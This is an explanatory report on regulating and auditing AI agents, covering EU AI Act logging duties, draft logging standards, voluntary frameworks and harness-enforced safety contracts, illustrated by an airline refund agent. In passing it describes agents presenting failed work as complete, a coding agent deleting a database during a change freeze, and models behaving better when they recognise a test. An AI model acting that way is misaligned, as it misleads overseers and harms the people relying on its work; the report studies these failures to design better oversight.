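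Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, may set a different period, according to the copy of the article published by activeMind.legal, a legal consultancy. Article 26 applies the same six-month minimum to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains.

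None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The airline's refund agent would probably fall outside both annexes. If the airline used the same model and harness to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs, the duties would apply. The Act therefore assigns duties according to a system's purpose, although the damage an agent can do depends largely on its tools.

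The Act leaves gaps even for the systems it covers. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, so if an outside search service holds the only record of what it returned to the agent, neither the provider nor the deployer has to keep that record. If an applicant complains after eight months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log. The three articles also don't require a hash chain or any other protection against a company rewriting its own records.

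The required content of the log is even less certain, because the appliedAI Institute points out that the Act does not specify what data to record. A company could store thousands of events and still leave out the name of the person who approved a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures there come from unclear roles, bad handovers or oversight that nobody exercised, and a log of system events does not capture these. The general wording of Article 12 also leaves room for a narrower reading.

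### The draft standards on logging

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage and open for comment.

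The European draft separates changes inside a system, such as a drop in performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers how to choose events through risk management and which events the deployer needs, and it refers to the international standard. Its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. Regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal duties it covers, so most companies would have little reason to log more than the standard requires. If the standard omits a field that reviewers need, such as the approver's role at the time, many logs will probably omit it too.

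### Voluntary rules and a recommendation

In January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced guidance specifically for organisations that deploy AI agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), and the government updated it in May. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: advance assessment and bounding of risks, meaningful human accountability, technical controls, and user responsibility. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. For example, an airline could ignore the guidance without breaking a rule, but it would still be responsible if its agent issued a wrong refund.

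Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the companies that build the models. The White House published the accord's first deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due a month later, when an independent board committee should also aim to meet to review compliance.

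Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and its dated commitments don't specify which records they may inspect. The lack of detail about records may matter more, since the first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR left out most of the attack.

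The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more than voluntary promises. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a system.

Australia's Joint Select Committee on AI published its final report on 24 November. According to the paraphrase in Neely (2026), *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, recommendation 22 is that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent does work for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. The report makes more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

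The recommendation does not require companies to keep a log, but it would give them a reason to, because a company held responsible for its agent needs evidence of what the agent did. It may be harder to decide how much of the blame belongs to the model's developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the law on liability for agents still has essential gaps, especially for developers.

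| Rule | Force | Limits | Determinism | Records and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | none in these articles | none | automatic logs, kept at least six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | voluntary, final draft in June 2026 | outside its stated scope | outside its stated scope | requirements for logging events |
| Singapore's framework | voluntary | risks bounded in advance | not among its four parts | accountable people, technical controls |
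| White House accord | voluntary | internal standards for safety controls | no dated commitment | outside auditor, board review |
| Australian recommendation 22 | advice to the government | none | none | accountability, which rewards good records |

Article 15 of the EU Act comes closest to requiring determinism, but it only requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A model that gets 98 per cent of cases right every month performs consistently, even if it gets different cases wrong each time.

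A legal duty to make the model's output deterministic would also be hard for a company that rents its model to meet, and it would not prevent mistakes. A duty on the monitor and the harness makes more sense, because both are ordinary code that the airline or its supplier can test.

### Clauses that can be tested

An auditor can check whether an agent is "bounded, deterministic and logged" only after someone specifies the limits, which part of the system must be deterministic, and what the log must contain. For the airline, the requirement might be written as six clauses.

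| Clause | Test | Evidence a reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| One run can make at most ten tool calls and pay out at most 500 dollars, including through sub-agents | replace the model with a script that keeps requesting refunds from three sub-agents at once | the test payment service's own list of calls and payments |
| The monitor gives the same verdict on the same call after the same trace | run stored traces through it twice, with forbidden calls added | two identical lists of verdicts, with every added call blocked |
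| The harness repeats its actions when given recorded inputs | replay randomly chosen runs with outside connections blocked | matching hashes for every prompt and tool call |
| Every refund has a log record with the amount, card and any approver | compare the log with a month of real payments | a list that the reviewer gets directly from the payment service |
| Later changes to the log are detectable | change one record in a copy, then delete the last two from another copy | both copies fail against a hash held outside the airline |
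| The full record of a run lasts at least six months | request randomly chosen runs that are five months old | complete records that match the outside hash |

The first test uses a script because the limit has to hold whatever the model does. If the auditor used a well-behaved model instead, the run might never reach ten calls, and a broken counter would pass. The second and third clauses require only the monitor and the harness to be deterministic, so the airline can satisfy them with a model whose output varies.

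The evidence should come from a source the agent cannot alter. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) builds this into its test system, HarnessAudit, which also hides the rules and checkpoints from the agent by loading them only after the run. Otherwise, a model that recognises the test might behave better than it does in real use. For the airline, the hidden rules could include the exact reservations where the auditor expects the agent to refuse.

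A clause can also specify which facts justify an action. *TraceGrant* (2026) attaches obligations to a task, each marked pending, active, verified or waived. A tool's result counts as evidence only if it satisfies an active obligation and came from the right tool with the right query. In the earlier example where the agent swapped two digits, the "not flown" result for R132 would stay in the agent's context but could not authorise the cancellation of R123. The system also tracks the remaining budget and whether the agent has already used a permission, which can help prevent it from issuing three refunds on one approval.

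A clause on human oversight needs different evidence from these software clauses. IAPP warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence. An auditor should instead ask for the reviewer's name and authority, the event that triggers a review, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The airline could test its reviewer by submitting a fake 600-dollar refund for approval, with an already used ticket attached, and seeing whether the reviewer notices.

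### Safety as a contract enforced by the harness

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for enforcing such clauses in code. They argue that developers rely too heavily on training to make agents safe. The tendencies a model learns in training may fail in situations unlike the training examples or when an attacker finds the right wording. A harness that blocks unapproved shell commands does so in any situation.

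Their contract prevents dangerous actions with limits and monitors, and it requires the harness to reject an agent's claim that it has finished until the trace contains evidence that a program can check. Evidence is "hard" if a deterministic checker can check it against an outside source, and "soft" if it depends on trusting what the model wrote. For R123, the payment service's record of 420 dollars is hard evidence, while the agent's message that the refund is on its way is soft. As written, the definition counts an event as hard evidence whenever the checker reaches a verdict, even if it rejects the event, so an implementer also has to require acceptance.

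Ng and colleagues support their position with four audits of public material. In the first, they collected 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether layered safeguards in the harness would have helped. They classed 40 as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's goals.

These numbers probably overstate what a harness would achieve in practice. Once an incident has happened, it is easy to name a rule that would have stopped it, but a developer has to think of the rule beforehand. The safety rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for a household robot in the AgentSpec tests apparently missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. The survey also leaves out the legitimate actions that the same safeguards would have blocked.

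The second audit covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which an AI system presented false or failed work as correct or complete. In one, Air Canada's assistant invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Checking the answer against the published policy would have caught the error before the customer relied on it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that checking the final claim comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something, as when a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes. Such cases need a permission check or a sandbox.

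The third audit is the most useful because it is based on a count of documented features rather than on judgements about what might have happened. Of 12 agent systems and harnesses, 11 captured tool output, but only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a benchmark, documented a gate that required checkable evidence before accepting the work. Most of the others left users to check artefacts the system had already collected. A gate could use these artefacts with little new recording.

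The last audit estimates from the titles of 28,560 conference papers that 8 to 12 times as many papers address training as address deployment safeguards. This suggests that researchers have neglected safeguards, but doesn't show that safeguards work better than training.

Ng and colleagues also argue that people can see when a system breaks a formal rule and can fix the fault within hours, whereas a model that exploits flaws in its training does so silently. They are too optimistic about formal rules. If the rule itself is wrong, as *Soteria*'s compensation formula was, the monitor reports no violation, and someone has to compare the payment with the original policy to find the error.

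Training is still necessary because a monitor that blocks a bad call doesn't replace it with a good one. Ng and colleagues accept that the model provides general guidance. Their case is strongest for actions with serious effects, where even occasional failures by a well-trained model would do too much harm.

### Judgement and open-ended work

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, relies more on the model's judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. Written rules cannot anticipate every situation, so a model that only followed them would have no guidance in the ones they missed.

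This is compatible with a contract for the harness. The airline could let its agent judge whether a customer's explanation deserves sympathy, while code prevents any refund above 500 dollars. The two conflict when good judgement calls for something the limit forbids. Suppose a storm strands a family overnight and the only available hotel costs 620 dollars. Under a strict limit, the agent can't cover the room and the family stays in the terminal. If the harness instead holds the payment for a person to approve, the family gets the room as long as someone approves it in time.

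A broader objection is that fixed workflows stop agents from changing course after seeing a result, which is what makes them useful. Part of this objection is well supported, because agents in the CaMeL tests were less successful when their plan was fixed in advance. Joshi and colleagues separately object that deterministic output hides rare answers and limits exploration. Neither finding is an argument against spending limits or logs, which leave the agent free to choose its next step.

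Ng and colleagues argue that the contract should restrict an agent's effects but not its thinking, in reply to the objection that creative, open-ended tasks have no standard a program could check. An agent can draft a letter in any way, but when it calls the tool that sends the letter, the harness checks the recipient, text, attachments and prior approval. If a task has no checkable standard, a person approves any action that would be unsafe to repeat.

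This works well when an agent does a lot of thinking and then takes one important action, but less well when it has to act to find out what to do next. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in a sandbox, where mistakes are reversible, and request approval once at the end. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has no sandbox, because every message reaches the other side and may commit the company. If a person approves every message, the agent saves little work, and the approver may stop reading them. If nobody approves them, the limits can cap the price but can't prevent a careless promise. The objection still holds for tasks like this.

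### Limits that follow the stakes

Neely answers that the requirement should depend on what the agent can do. An agent that drafts a summary or books a meeting needs only a chat log, and demanding formal records for it would be "governance theatre". An agent needs stricter records once it spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. Neely cites a demonstration of ServiceNow's AI Passport, a product that enforces limits from outside the model. An agent allowed to refund less than $25 made an $18 refund, and the software stopped a $40 one.

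Two refunds in a vendor's demonstration show what the limit is for, but they are almost no evidence of how reliable it is. The principle is sound, and resembles the proposal by Liu Yanglet and colleagues to require more proof for riskier steps. It avoids burdening harmless tasks and focuses reviewers' attention on actions that could hurt someone.

The stakes are hard to judge beforehand. Neely would exempt an agent that only summarises customer feedback, but the summarising agent in the AEGIS example could also delete a database table, so the task description is a poor guide. A better rule would classify an agent by the most harmful action its tools and passwords allow. A summarising agent with read-only access would then need few controls, while one that can delete records would need full controls. This would also give developers a reason to remove access the agent doesn't need. An exemption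 based on the size of a single action would still need a limit on the combined size of the agent's actions.

### The cost to small developers

Ng and colleagues consider the added work manageable, because many systems already log their actions and run automated tests. They expect most of the work to be a one-time effort to define the evidence each task requires. This underestimates the maintenance. The airline will change its fares, tools and refund policy, and each change can make an old rule wrong. Even *Soteria*, which was written by specialists, had to correct its formulas after auditing the results.

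Most of the expense is people's time, which costs far more than storage and computing. Much of that time is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose writing and testing the rules for refunds takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. In the first year, that is about 5 cents per cancellation for an airline with 200 cancellations a day, and about $5.50 for a travel agency with two a day.

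Smaller companies may struggle to pay for outside audits. Dynamic Business reports that the Australian committee found small and medium-sized firms want to use AI more but lack the capacity and money. If every agent needed an outside auditor, some of these firms would give up useful agents or run them without telling anyone.

Shared tools could reduce the cost. A payment service could offer refund limits and idempotency keys to all its customers, and a framework could supply a log with the necessary fields. The travel agency would then only have to choose its limits. But it would inherit any fault in the framework, and in Khan's tests some popular frameworks repeated completed actions after a crash. A regulator could test a common framework once, instead of asking each small firm to prove that the framework works. Each firm would still have to show that its own rules match its policy, since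 a supplier can't know, for example, that the travel agency treats flown tickets as non-refundable.

A developer's size is a poor reason for a complete exemption. A customer who loses 420 dollars is harmed just as much when the company has only five employees. An exemption for agents with small, reversible effects would help many small firms without exposing their customers to larger losses.

### Mistaking a complete log for proof of safety

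A logging duty could make companies less careful if they treat the log as the goal. An airline could record every prompt, protect the records with hashes, keep them for six months and never read them. The airline would satisfy an auditor who checked only whether the log existed, even if its AI agent sent one refund in 200 to a customer who had already flown.

Evidence gates reduce this risk by requiring a check, but the check may be too narrow. Ng and colleagues cite a study of AI-written software patches that had passed a coding benchmark. When researchers ran more of the developers' own tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. The original passing results were genuine, but they covered only the tests someone had chosen to run. Similarly, a payment record can prove that the airline refunded 420 dollars without showing that the customer was entitled to it.

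A law could guard against this by making companies use their logs. It could require the airline to have a person check a random sample of cancellations each month against the written policy, report the error rate, and explain what it changed. Suppose the reviewer checks 300 cancellations and finds no errors. At 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean two wrong decisions a day if the airline handles 200 cancellations daily. A regulator would learn more about the customers' risk from that figure than from a certificate that the log is complete, though a sample of this size could easily miss a rare error that does serious harm.
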